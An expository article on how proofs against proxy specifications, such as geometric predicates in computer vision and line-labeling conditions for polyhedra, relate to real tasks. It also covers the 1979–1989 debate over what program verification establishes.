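# Heuristic specifications in computer vision: what a proof against a proxy shows about the real task

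## What a program proof says and what the task requires

Computer vision programs extract information from images, such as where the walls of a room are, whether a bolt is missing, or how far away the next car is. Such a program takes a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and produces a description of the scene. Engineers usually know well enough what they want the program to do, but they have no exact statement of it in terms of these numbers. For example, nobody has written down which grids show a pedestrian. Engineers instead write down something else that a computer can check, often a *geometric predicate*, which is a true-or-false condition on points, lines, regions or distances, such as "these two painted lines are parallel and twelve feet apart".

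A *heuristic specification* is a condition that engineers choose because it usually agrees with what people want, even though it does not define what they want. The term is descriptive, as the field has no settled name for such conditions. A heuristic specification is one kind of *proxy*, which is any specification, score or objective that stands in for the real aim. Even if engineers prove that a program computes the condition correctly, the program can still be bad at its real task. How bad depends on factors the proof does not cover.

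### A proof about a small program

The usual form for stating what a program proof establishes comes from C. A. R. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). It is written P {Q} R, where Q is a program. P, the *precondition*, must be true of the program's variables before it runs, and R, which textbooks now call the *postcondition*, will be true of them when it finishes. Together, P and R form a *specification*, a precise condition on inputs and outputs.

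Hoare's example divides one whole number, x, by another, y, by repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, and q ends at 3. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is less than y.

The equation holds at the start because x = x + y × 0. Each pass lowers r by y and raises y × q by y, so their sum stays the same. The loop stops only when r is less than y, which is the other half of the postcondition. The proof covers all numbers without testing any of them.

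Hoare called the proved property "necessary (but not sufficient)" for correctness. For example, if y is 0, the loop never ends, but the theorem still holds because it concerns only what is true on completion. Hoare pointed out that the rules gave no basis for proving that a program stops. A worse case is a program that simply sets x, r and q to 0 and y to 1. It provably satisfies the postcondition for every input without dividing anything, because afterwards 0 = 0 + 1 × 0 and 0 is less than 1.

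The repair is to also require that the loop ends and that x and y keep their starting values. This is easy because everyone agrees what division is, so a reader can tell when the condition is complete. Hoare's case for program proof rested on this kind of agreement. His method applies if one can describe the user's intentions rigorously as assertions about the values of variables, which is possible for division.

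In software engineering, *verification* is checking that a program meets its specification, and *validation* is finding out whether the specification is the right one. In 1984 Barry Boehm phrased the two as questions, repeated in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" Course slides from UC Irvine, citing the same work, define validation less clearly, as evaluating finished software for compliance with its requirements. Read literally, that definition could let a program pass validation even if its requirements were mistaken. Pezzè and Young avoid this problem in their textbook by defining validation as comparing the specification with people's actual needs. NASA advises engineers to keep asking Boehm's second question throughout design, while changes are still affordable.

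### From the program to the world

The requirements for a vision program are about things in the world, such as doors and roads, but the program's variables hold numbers from a sensor. In the 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how a statement about the numbers can support a conclusion about the world. The main texts are Jackson's lecture "The World and the Machine" (1995) and their joint paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Universities still teach the scheme; Godfrey, Berry and Trefler call it the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023).

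In this scheme, a *requirement* is a condition on the world that the machine should bring about, such as "the car hits no obstacle". A *domain assumption* is a statement about the world that should hold whatever the machine does, such as "wet roads reflect headlights" or "a certain sensor fires when touched". The specification refers only to signals that the machine and the world share. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which takes its definitions from "Four Dark Corners", describes a requirement as "intended to express the desires of the customer". The *task* is those desires, whether or not anyone has written them down.

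An argument that a program does its task then has three steps:

1. The program meets the specification S.
2. S, together with the domain assumptions W, implies the requirement R.
3. R captures the task.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) writes the middle step as E, S ⊢ R, using E for "environment" instead of W. The symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce R from E and S with no further knowledge of the world.

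A proof of the program establishes only that the program meets S. One can also prove by logic that R follows from W and S, but that proof is useful only if W is true, which depends on how roads, lamps and lenses behave. The people who want the task done have to judge whether R captures it. The *specification gap* is the unjustified part of the inference from "the program meets S" to "the program does the task". Zave has summed up "Four Dark Corners" by saying that the environment "is the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

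In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) describe a zoo turnstile with a coin slot. The zoo's owners require that entries never exceed payments. The software receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can send signals to lock and unlock the barrier. The requirement cannot serve as a specification because it refers to entries, and the software gets no signal when a visitor enters.

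Facts about the turnstile supply the missing step. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so the number of entries always equals the number of pushes or is one less. If pushes never exceed coins, entries cannot either. A locked barrier prevents pushes, and hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. The software therefore has to lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the push that uses up the last coin, which a programmer can implement and verify. If the damper wears out and a second visitor pushes after half a second, the program still meets its specification, but that visitor enters without paying.

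The consequences can be worse than lost fares. In *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, van Lamsweerde recounts an accident that Jackson used as an example. On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landing in heavy rain at Warsaw overran the runway and caught fire, and two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft's software was supposed to allow reverse thrust and the wing panels called ground spoilers only when the plane was on the ground. No sensor detects that directly, so the designers used substitutes. The software required a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg or, for the spoilers alone, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The crew expected a crosswind and, following the manual, touched down tilted to the right, so the left gear met the runway nine seconds after the right. Meanwhile the wheels slid on a film of water and did not turn fast enough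 to allow the spoilers.

Van Lamsweerde traces the problem to an unstated domain assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. This is normally true, but not when a plane aquaplanes. He says only that the accident "might have resulted" from this assumption, and he is right to be cautious, since the main cause was the crew's decisions, some of which relied on poor wind information. Still, the software did what its conditions called for, and proving that it did would not have changed the outcome. Finding the bad assumption requires knowledge of how planes behave on wet runways. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study of the research literature, reports that validating requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the field.

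The step from requirement to task can also fail. In van Lamsweerde's example, a car should release its handbrake automatically when the driver wants to set off, and the requirement is that the handbrake releases when the engine speeds up. Even if the program is correct and the sensor and brake mechanism work perfectly, the handbrake can release when nobody means to drive, because starting the air conditioning on a hot day also speeds up the engine. The system then meets the requirement, but the requirement poorly captures what people wanted.

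The handbrake failure can also be seen as another false assumption. On this view, the real requirement was "the handbrake releases when the driver wants to start", and the designers wrongly assumed that an engine speeds up only when a driver presses the pedal. Van Lamsweerde analyzes it this way, as a chain of arguments leading to higher and higher aims. This is a good way to find mistakes, but the chain has to stop somewhere. Jackson and Zave ask whether the turnstile's requirement is really about admitting visitors or about the zoo's profits, and whether the developers might recommend selling the zoo for its land. Whatever requirement somebody writes at the top, deduction from it can't show whether it is what people want.

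### A door finder

The specification for division could be complete, but a specification for everyday objects in images generally cannot. A definition of a door has to give a condition that is both *necessary*, meaning that every door meets it, and *sufficient*, meaning that everything that meets it is a door.

A hypothetical program looks for doors in images. It reports "door" for a region if and only if the region's outline is an upright rectangle whose height is between 1.8 and 2.5 times its width. The engineers have defined "upright" and "rectangle" in terms of pixels, so the condition is exact.

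A door 2.0 meters high and 0.9 wide has a ratio of 2.2 when the camera faces it squarely, so it passes. As the door turns away from the camera, its apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the angle, and the ratio exceeds 2.5 past about 27 degrees and reaches 3.1 at 45 degrees. If the turned door is also close to the camera, its nearer edge looks taller and the outline is no longer a rectangle. A coat stand in front of the door also breaks up the outline. The condition is therefore not necessary for something to be a door. It is not sufficient either, because a bookcase of the same size meets it, as do many tall windows. Adding more geometry would help with the bookcase but could not rule out every false match, because a good enough life-size photograph of a door, pasted on a wall, could produce the same pixels as the door.

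The numbers that follow are also invented. The engineers collect 1,000 image regions, and people label each one by hand as a door or something else. These labels are the *ground truth*, the answers that count as correct for scoring.

| | Predicate accepts | Predicate rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doors | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other things | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The engineers then prove that, for every input, the program's output matches the condition on height and width. The program finds 40 of the 50 doors, a *recall* of 80%, and 40 of its 100 reports are right, a *precision* of 40%. It gives the right answer for 930 of the 1,000 regions, but a program that never reports a door would be right for 950.

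The program meets S, but the requirement R is that it report a region exactly when the region shows a door. Getting from S to R requires the domain assumption that a region has the chosen shape exactly when it shows a door. The argument fails because that assumption is false for 70 of the 1,000 regions. Ten show doors that lack the shape, and sixty show other things that have it. Meeting R would not guarantee success at the task either. If the task is to guide a robot out of a building, even a perfect door finder will send it into cupboards, because they have doors too.

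A flawless door finder would violate this specification on the same 70 regions, and anyone verifying it would have to report it as faulty. Hoare's condition was at least necessary, so a division program that violated it was certainly wrong. Because the condition here is neither necessary nor sufficient, a program that fails verification may still do the task correctly.

A weaker assumption is true: in images like these, four doors in five have the shape, and so do about 6% of other things. That supports a weaker requirement, stated in percentages. Van Lamsweerde notes that such requirements make the whole derivation much more complicated, and that engineers have little support for handling them. A program that meets such a requirement may also stop meeting it where doors are rarer. In a warehouse where only 10 regions in 1,000 are doors and both rates are unchanged, the program accepts 8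 doors and about 63 other things, so only about 11% of its reports are right, even though the proof still holds.

Redefining the terms is a bad way to close the gap between the proof and the task. If the documentation defines "door" as an upright rectangle with the right proportions, the program finds every door by definition, and the proof seems to show it. Jackson illustrates the problem with a warehouse. The *expected* stock of widgets can be defined as everything received minus everything issued, while the *actual* stock is what somebody finds by counting. Saying that the two are equal is a claim about the world, that there is no theft or other loss, which may be false, and using "stock" for both hides that claim. Jackson thought a similar lack of clear terms contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was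 open. The indicator followed the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve.

### Why engineers write such specifications

The door finder's specification is still defensible. Jackson himself advises building descriptions on terms that people can apply reliably, and not trusting a word just because everyone uses it. His example is the airline term "flight", which may or may not cover a cancelled flight or one that two planes fly in two legs. "Door" is unclear in the same way, because people may disagree about a cat flap, a garden gate or a doorway with no door in it. But two people who measure the same outline will get nearly the same ratio. That agreement makes the condition checkable, and without a checkable condition there would be nothing to prove a program against.

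The condition also helps explain the program's errors. When the program misses a door, an engineer can look up the measurement, find a ratio of 3.1, and see that the door stood at an angle. She can then widen the limits and count how many more bookcases the program mistakes for doors.

A heuristic specification is often nearly right, which is enough for some purposes. The hypothetical program cuts 1,000 regions to 100 and keeps four-fifths of the doors. Someone making a floor plan saves most of an afternoon, because they will check all 100 candidates and can add the missing doors from memory. But the program isn't accurate enough for a robot that drives toward whatever it reports, because three in five of the reported regions are not doors.

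## Interpreting line drawings by geometric rules, 1968 to 1988

Nobody can define a door in terms of pixels, but some shapes look easier to define. A *polyhedron* is a solid with flat faces, such as a brick or a pyramid. Its edges are straight, so a drawing of it consists of straight lines, and geometry determines which lines it produces from a given viewpoint. From the 1960s, researchers worked on the reverse problem of working out which solid objects a drawing shows. This problem was a good candidate for a visual task that could be completely specified.

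In *Machine Interpretation of Line Drawings*, Sugihara (1986) studies only polyhedra because the desired output can at least be stated mathematically. He argues that asking for a machine that interprets drawings as people do "is not a good specification for the design of an intelligent machine", since different people see different things in the same drawing. Even so, an exact condition for polyhedra was not found until 1984, and it rejected drawings that people understand without difficulty.

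The earliest program, which Roberts described in 1965, compared each drawing with a fixed set of known shapes. Later programs relied on general rules about lines instead.

### Guzmán's links

Guzman-Arenas (1968), in *Computer Recognition of Three-Dimensional Objects in a Visual Scene*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, described a program called SEE. (Later authors call him Guzmán.) SEE took a line drawing of a pile of blocks and sorted its regions, the areas between the lines, into groups, one for each block. It collected its evidence at *junctions*, the points where lines meet:

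- At a *fork*, three lines meet with less than 180 degrees between neighbors, as at the near corner of a brick. SEE linked all three regions.
- At an *arrow*, two barbs lie on either side of a shaft. SEE linked the two regions that touch the shaft.
- At a *T*, one line stops against another. SEE looked for a second T in line with the first, as when a bar runs behind a post, and linked the two visible parts of the bar.

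SEE first merged two groups of regions if they shared two strong links. It then merged groups that shared one strong link and one weak link. Weak links came from less reliable clues, such as nearly parallel lines. Finally, a leftover region could join a group through one link if that was the region's only link. Guzman-Arenas reasoned that a wrong grouping would usually need two misplaced links.

Guzman-Arenas revised the rules as he found drawings that SEE got wrong. The three links from a fork were not always correct, so SEE suppressed some of them depending on the neighboring junctions. For a drawing of a bridge, he added a rule about three parallel lines with a T on the middle one, which turned out to prevent an error on a different drawing too. He also reported errors that remained. SEE separated one stack of blocks correctly, but missed one of the inner cubes when he added another block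 on the right. *Interpreting Pictures of Polyhedral Scenes* (Mackworth, 1973) cites a 1970 memo by Patrick Winston for another fault, SEE's tendency to treat a hole in an object as a separate object.

Sugihara judged that SEE worked well on many complicated drawings, but that its rules had no logical foundation and anyone could easily draw pictures that fooled it. Even a proof that SEE followed its rules would have shown little about blocks, because no theorem connected links with solids.

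### A catalogue of corners

In 1971 David Huffman and Max Clowes independently proposed a better-founded substitute, which labels each line as one of three kinds of edge. A *convex* edge, marked +, sticks out toward the viewer with both its faces visible, like the near edge of a brick. A *concave* edge, marked −, is a crease, like the line where the brick meets the floor. At an *occluding* edge only one of the two faces is visible, and it hides whatever lies behind. This edge is marked with an arrowhead that points along the line so that the hiding face is on its right. Since the arrowhead can point either way, each line has four possible labels.

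Huffman and Clowes assumed that exactly three faces meet at every corner and that the viewpoint is general, meaning that a slight movement of the viewer would not change how the lines meet. These domain assumptions make a complete list of corners possible. Three planes through a point cut the space around it into eight parts. To build the list, one fills some of these parts with material, looks at the point from each empty part, and writes down the visible lines with their labels. Owens (1997) notes in *Interpreting line drawings* that only the cases with one, three, five or seven filled parts need considering, because the others repeat these or break the assumptions.

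The resulting catalogue is short. An *L* is a junction of two lines that are not in line with each other.

| Junction | Conceivable labelings | Legal labelings |
|---|---:|---:|
| L | 16 | 6 |
| Arrow | 64 | 3 |
| Fork | 64 | 5 |
| T | 64 | 4 |
| Total | 208 | 18 |

The figure of 208 comes from *Constraint Propagation in line labelling*, a page of Cambridge engineering course notes. Four possible labels per line give 16 combinations for a junction of two lines and 64 for a junction of three. A T appears where a nearer edge crosses in front of a farther one, rather than at a corner, so its crossbar must be occluding, while its stem can have any of the four labels. Sugihara reports 12 legal labelings out of 104 for the same catalogue because he leaves out the T and counts the rotated versions of a fork as one.

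A drawing is *labelable* if one can give every line a single label, the same at both ends, so that every junction matches an entry in the catalogue.

### Labeling a tetrahedron

Owens's example is a four-sided outline with one diagonal. Its corners are A at the top, B on the right, C at the bottom and D on the left, and the diagonal runs from A to C. The drawing looks like a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, with one edge toward the viewer. Each of the five lines can take one of four labels, so there are 1,024 combinations.

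A and C are arrows with the diagonal as their shaft. The three legal labelings of an arrow are:

1. a convex shaft with two concave barbs;
2. a concave shaft with two convex barbs;
3. a convex shaft with two occluding barbs, where the body lies between the barbs.

B and D are L junctions, and in every legal labeling of an L at least one line is occluding. Both lines of an L separate the same two regions, so if neither were occluding, two flat faces would meet along two different lines, which is impossible because two different planes can meet along only one line.

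If the diagonal were concave, all four outer lines would be convex, and B would have two convex lines, which is illegal. So the diagonal is convex, and A and C each have either two concave barbs or two occluding ones. If A and C both had concave barbs, B would have two concave lines, which is also illegal. Three labelings remain. If all four outer lines are occluding, the tetrahedron floats in space. If the lines at the bottom are concave, it stands on a table, and if the lines at the top are concave, it hangs from another surface, such as a wall.

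David Waltz (1972) found a way to do most of this without trying whole combinations. His method, called *filtering*, starts with every legal labeling at each junction and deletes those that no labeling at the other end of a line can match. In this drawing, A and C start with three labelings each, and B and D with six each. No legal labeling of an arrow junction has arrowheads running counterclockwise around this outline, which eliminates three labelings at B and three at D. None of the remaining labelings at B and D includes a convex line, so A and C each lose the labeling with convex barbs. This leaves two labelings each at A and C and three each at B and D, and a short search through them finds the three answers.

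The savings are greater for drawings with more lines. Sugihara's main example is a pyramid with its top sliced off. Seen from above, it appears as a small triangle inside a larger one, with three lines joining their corners. Its nine lines allow 262,144 combinations of labels, of which four are legal. Owens says that the running time of Waltz's method is, on average, roughly proportional to the number of lines.

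Waltz also added labels for shadows and cracks, which increased the catalogue to several thousand junctions. The extra labels tended to make drawings less ambiguous. For example, a shadow can show whether an object stands on the floor or floats above it.

### Labelable drawings of impossible objects

Because the catalogue is complete, every correct drawing of a solid that satisfies the assumptions has a legal labeling. Labelability is therefore a necessary condition for a correct drawing in this restricted world, a guarantee that SEE's links did not provide. But the guarantee depends on the assumption that exactly three faces meet at each corner. A square pyramid seen from above has four lines meeting at its tip, and the catalogue has no entry for that junction.

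Labelability is not sufficient either. In a correct drawing of a brick with a notch cut out of the middle of its top front edge, the top and front faces meet along two short segments, one on each side of the notch, which lie on one straight line. If we move the right-hand end of the right segment slightly down the page, together with the other lines that meet there, every junction keeps its type, so the old labels are still legal and both segments are still labeled convex. But the segments no longer line up, so no solid with flat faces can produce the drawing.

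*On Effectively Labeling Planar Projections of Polyhedra* (Kirousis, 1987) includes a labelable drawing with this defect, and Sugihara gives another. The catalogue excludes the defect at an L, where both lines meet at one junction. On the notched brick the two segments do not share a junction, so checking one junction at a time, or the two ends of one line, does not detect it.

Mackworth wrote his program POLY partly because Clowes's program accepted polyhedra that cannot exist. POLY represents each face by a point on a separate diagram, whose position gives the face's slope. If two faces meet at an edge, the line between their points must be perpendicular to that edge in the drawing. On the notched brick, the top and front faces meet along two segments that run in different directions, so the line between their points would have to be perpendicular to both. This is possible only if the two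 points coincide, but then the faces would have the same slope and form no ridge.

POLY therefore catches this error, but Sugihara lists Mackworth's test among several conditions from the 1970s and early 1980s that were necessary but not sufficient. Each one excluded more impossible drawings, but some still passed.

### Sugihara's exact condition

Sugihara published a necessary and sufficient condition in *An algebraic and combinatorial approach to the analysis of line drawings* (1984). In his book, he applies it to a labeled drawing to decide whether any solids fit both the lines and the labels.

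Put the drawing in the x–y plane, with the viewer far away in the positive z direction. For each vertex, x and y are known from the drawing and the depth z is unknown. Each face lies on a plane

ax + by + z + c = 0,

where a, b and c are unknown. If a certain vertex lies on a certain face, its coordinates must satisfy that face's equation. Since x and y are known numbers, the equation is linear in the unknowns. A drawing with n vertices and m faces has n + 3m unknowns.

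The labels supply inequalities, which are also linear. If two faces meet at a convex edge, a vertex elsewhere on one face must lie behind the plane of the other, and at a concave edge it must lie in front. At an occluding edge, the partly hidden face must lie behind the midpoint of the edge.

Sugihara proved that a labeled drawing shows a scene of polyhedra if and only if the equations and inequalities have a common solution. *Linear programming*, a standard method for such systems, can check this. One direction of the proof is easy, because a real solid that matches the drawing provides a solution. For the other direction, a solution gives a plane for each region of the drawing. One can then build a solid that produces the drawing by cutting each plane to the shape of its region, extending it slightly where another face hides it, and adding material behind it where the viewer cannot see.

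The notched brick fails this test. Let the top face have the numbers a₁, b₁, c₁ and the front face a₂, b₂, c₂. An endpoint of either segment lies on both faces, and subtracting its two equations gives

(a₁ − a₂)x + (b₁ − b₂)y + (c₁ − c₂) = 0.

Unless all three differences are zero, this describes a straight line in the drawing, and every endpoint has to lie on it. The endpoints do not all lie on one line, so the differences must be zero and the two faces lie on the same plane. But the + label requires part of one face to be strictly behind the plane of the other, which is a contradiction.

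### Why the exact condition rejected good drawings

The same algebra rejects most drawings of a truncated pyramid. The three sloping sides of a real truncated pyramid, extended upward, meet at the missing tip, and so do the three edges between them. In a correct drawing, the lines for these edges must therefore pass through a single point when extended. If one corner is slightly out of place, the lines do not meet at one point, and the equations have no solution that fits the labels. Drawing more carefully does not help, because a computer rounds the coordinates.

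Sugihara calls this problem "superstrictness", and the 1984 paper describes the condition as a theoretical but impractical solution. The proof is sound, but it is about the requirement that some polyhedra produce exactly these lines. A designer who sketches a truncated pyramid wants the computer to recover the pyramid, and the requirement is wrong for that task. The labeling scheme, which ignores exact positions, gives the designer the right reading of this sketch, although that reading is a mistake by the exact standard.

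Some drawings are safe from small errors, and Sugihara found a way to recognize them by counting. For a group of faces, let V be the number of vertices, F the number of faces, and R the number of times a vertex lies on a face. A drawing is safe if every group of two or more faces satisfies

V + 3F ≥ R + 4.

The left side counts the unknowns. R is the number of equations, and the 4 reflects four ways to change any solid without changing its drawing: moving it farther away, slanting its depth from left to right, slanting its depth from top to bottom, and stretching it in depth. If the unknowns outnumber the equations by fewer than 4, the equations have a useful solution only for special positions of the vertices. The truncated pyramid has 6 visible vertices and 4 visible faces. Its three four-sided faces and one triangle give R = 15, so the left side is 18 and the right side is 19, and the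 pyramid fails the test. A tetrahedron with three visible faces has V = 4, F = 3 and R = 9, so both sides are 13 and it passes.

When a drawing fails the count, Sugihara's method drops equations until it passes. For the truncated pyramid, the method only needs to drop the requirement that one corner lie on the third of its three faces. The program solves the remaining equations, calculates where the three planes meet, and moves the corner there. It then rechecks the labels and inequalities and measures how far the corner has moved. If the distance is below a threshold, which depends on the application, the program accepts the original drawing.

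The repair involves choices that the theorem does not settle. Sugihara shows that one incorrect drawing of a six-faced block can be fixed by moving any one of its corners. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, moving corners with short edges first, since their positions are more likely to be wrong. The threshold is also a matter of judgment. If the end of the notched brick's edge is a millimeter too low, people will probably see a careless drawing of a real brick, but if it is two centimeters too low, they may see an impossible one. Sugihara says that the verdict on a similar drawing depends on the threshold. So the practical program again has a heuristic specification, though a much better one than SEE's, because every drawing it accepts is close to an exact drawing of a solid. Some impossible figures fail at any threshold, because their occluding edges require contradictory depths wherever one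 moves the corners.

The exact condition can also accept drawings that people reject. Sugihara classified twelve "anomalous pictures", which psychologists call pictures of impossible objects. Four were correct, meaning that some arrangement of flat-faced solids would produce exactly those lines. People presumably reject them because they expect more ordinary shapes.

### The cost of checking

Kirousis and Papadimitriou (1988), in *The complexity of recognizing polyhedral scenes*, proved that deciding whether a set of lines is a view of opaque polyhedra is *NP-complete*, even if every corner has three faces and there are no shadows. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The hard part is finding the right labels, since Sugihara's test takes only polynomial time once a drawing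 has them. Many drawings are easier than the worst case. Kirousis's labeling method takes time proportional to the size of the drawing if one line at each fork is known to be convex or concave. The drawing itself often reveals such a line, which he thinks may explain why Waltz's filtering did so well.

This theorem concerns how long it takes to check a specification, not whether the specification is right. Even a computer that could label any drawing instantly would accept the misdrawn notched brick if labelability were its only test, and would reject a slightly crooked pyramid if it used the exact equations without the repair.

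### Missing lines and missing depth

All these conditions require a finished line drawing, which a camera does not supply. Cooper (2001), in *The Interpretation of Line Drawings with Contrast Failure and Shadows*, points out that Sugihara's exact test assumes a perfect projection with no missing lines, which limits its use to drawings that people enter by hand. In a photograph, the edge between two parallel surfaces of the same material can disappear if both receive the same light, and parallel surfaces are common in manufactured objects. Shadows also add lines where the object has no edge.

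Either error changes the problem that the program solves. If the line between the top and front faces is missing from a photograph of a brick, the two regions merge into one, and the equations require all six of their corners to lie on a single plane. Sugihara's repair can move a misplaced corner, but it cannot restore a missing line. Cooper found that a program can still recover some information after such losses, often including which corners lie on the same plane.

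Even a perfect drawing leaves the solid largely undetermined. The exact condition tests whether any solid fits the drawing, and if one does, infinitely many do. A shallow box and a deep one can produce the same lines, and the back of either may have any shape that the front hides. To choose among them, Sugihara adds other information, such as edge lengths from a designer or texture and shading from an image. A robot arm that has to grasp the box also needs this information, because the labels indicate which edges stick out but not how far away they are.

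## The dispute over what program proofs establish, 1979 to 1989

Sugihara's exact condition for line drawings had a sound proof, but it rejected sketches that designers wanted their computers to accept. In the same period, other computer scientists argued over what a proof about any program is worth. Much of the argument appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, and some of it was bad-tempered.

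### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. They rarely write out a complete formal deduction. They explain a proof to colleagues, submit it to referees, and trust it more as other people restate it, generalize it and use it. Finding an error this way can take years. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In a later case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group's proof supported the American result.

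De Millo and colleagues thought a proof earns trust only when people read and reuse it. The proof of even a small program can fill dozens of pages with routine algebra, and they expected that nobody would ever read one. They therefore concluded that verification was "bound to fail".

A computer can do part of the job of someone reading a proof, which is to check that each step follows from earlier ones. De Millo and colleagues were wrong to think fully automatic verifiers were out of the question. Computers now check very long formal proofs, and AI systems write many of them. A reader also judges whether the theorem was the right one to prove, and a proof checker does not. Recent proposals to prove AI systems safe have revived the dispute about that judgment. The 1979 paper holds up better on this question. It describes a programmer who submits a program to an automatic verifier and gets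 back the message "VERIFIED". He knows that the program matches its specification, but not how reliable it is, within what limits it works, or what happens beyond them.

They added that real specifications are long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railroad needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. Specifications also change daily or even hourly, and a proof may not carry over to a program that differs by a single line. These are mostly complaints about the work a proof takes. They matter less as proofs get easier to produce, and they do not show that a finished proof of the payroll program would be worthless.

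They also object that proving a program agrees with its specification is informative only if the two have independent origins. In practice, programmers consult the specification when they fix the program, and they revise the specification after seeing the program fail. This hardly matters for division, because a reader can judge Hoare's postcondition without knowing where it came from. It matters more for the door finder, because its program and specification make the same comparison of height with width. Proving that they agree can catch a coding mistake, but it gives no independent evidence that the comparison identifies doors.

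De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step between them has to be informal. They thought this was self-evident and were dismayed to learn that it was controversial. The informal step is part of the chain from program to task, and no proof of the program can supply it. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a developer of statistical software who supported them could not recall one case in ten years in which a correctness proof would have been useful. The writer also distinguished bugs from errors in the specification, and a program proof can rule out only the bugs.

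The three authors accepted some proofs about programs. They agreed that people read and discuss proofs of small algorithms, and they called the desire to make programs correct valuable. But they denied that large systems are just many small algorithms put together. They also asked colleagues not to stake all research on verification, even if their own argument turned out to be wrong.

### The moon over Thule

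*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, contains the best-known example in the dispute. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Officials doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and Khrushchev was in New York. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. An attempt to override the false alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

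Smith explained the failure with a diagram of three boxes: the computer, a model, and the world. The model is the designers' account of the situation, and it has to leave things out. For example, the model behind a traffic light program may assume that vehicles contain enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, although bicycles do not. Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of the model. A correctness proof shows that the two are compatible, but it does not address how the model relates to the world. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

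On this account, a domain assumption failed at Thule. The software treated certain echoes as missiles, which is reasonable only if nothing else returns such echoes. The designers had not thought of the moon, so a specification based on their model would have left it out too. Smith saw no reason to think a proof would have revealed the problem.

He also gave an arithmetic example of a specification going wrong. Suppose a program must split a number C into factors A and B, and the specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, a program that provably meets this specification can return 1 and 14. If the programmer then forbids 1 as a factor, a program that provably meets the new specification can return −1 and −14.

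This example is easy to repair. For a number that has smaller factors, requiring A and B to be whole numbers greater than 1 completes the specification, just as a few extra conditions did for division. Smith's other example, a contract for a refrigerator, is harder to repair. A buyer might ask for an inside temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, but a cold plastic bag could satisfy that, and so could a refrigerator that shoots out projectiles when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator fails the condition when a customer unplugs it or runs a toaster inside it. Like the shape condition for doors, the temperature condition is neither sufficient nor necessary, and each repair leaves further cases that nobody has thought of.

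Smith said that computer science had no theory of how models relate to the world. Jackson and Zave's scheme, published a decade later, partly answers him by requiring engineers to write down their assumptions about the world. An engineer who has to write "only missiles return echoes like these" may well think of the moon. But Smith warns at the end of his paper that there will always be another moonrise, and the scheme cannot rule one out because it cannot show that the list of assumptions is complete.

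He still thought proofs were useful, because trying to construct one forces people to make their model explicit, and they often find bugs as they do. He also allowed that modeling is more likely to work in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called "systematic domains", such as warehouse inventories, where the relevant objects and relationships are clear in advance. For everything else, he trusted long use under real conditions more than a proof, which he saw as "added insurance". A simulation can't replace real use, because its designers also build it from a model.

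### Fetzer and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) went further, concluding in *Program verification* that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm by deduction because it is an abstract structure, but a running program is part of a physical process, and only experience shows how physical things behave. For example, if a faulty memory chip changes a digit while Hoare's division program is running, the remainder can be wrong even though the proof is flawless.

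In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that he was attacking a goal that nobody had. In his answer, printed with their letter, Fetzer said that Hoare had that goal. He admitted that one of his sentences, about programs in assembly language, might be literally false. He denied having called verification useless and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the belief that it can guarantee how a program performs.

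Hoare is a doubtful example of that belief. He wrote that one can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text, but he added "in any given environment", which one prominent quotation in the debate left out. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012), a bibliography of the dispute, quotes him on what remains uncertain once people have proved the program, the compiler and the hardware design correct. Hoare wrote that confidence in the results is then "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which is very nearly the exception Fetzer insisted on.

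The claim that nobody can verify a running program is also false if taken literally. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, points out that a specification can be a statement that is always true. Any program meets it on any hardware, and the proof takes one step, but such a specification rules nothing out. Fetzer is still right about useful specifications, because a guarantee that a machine will print the correct remainder depends on facts about the machine.

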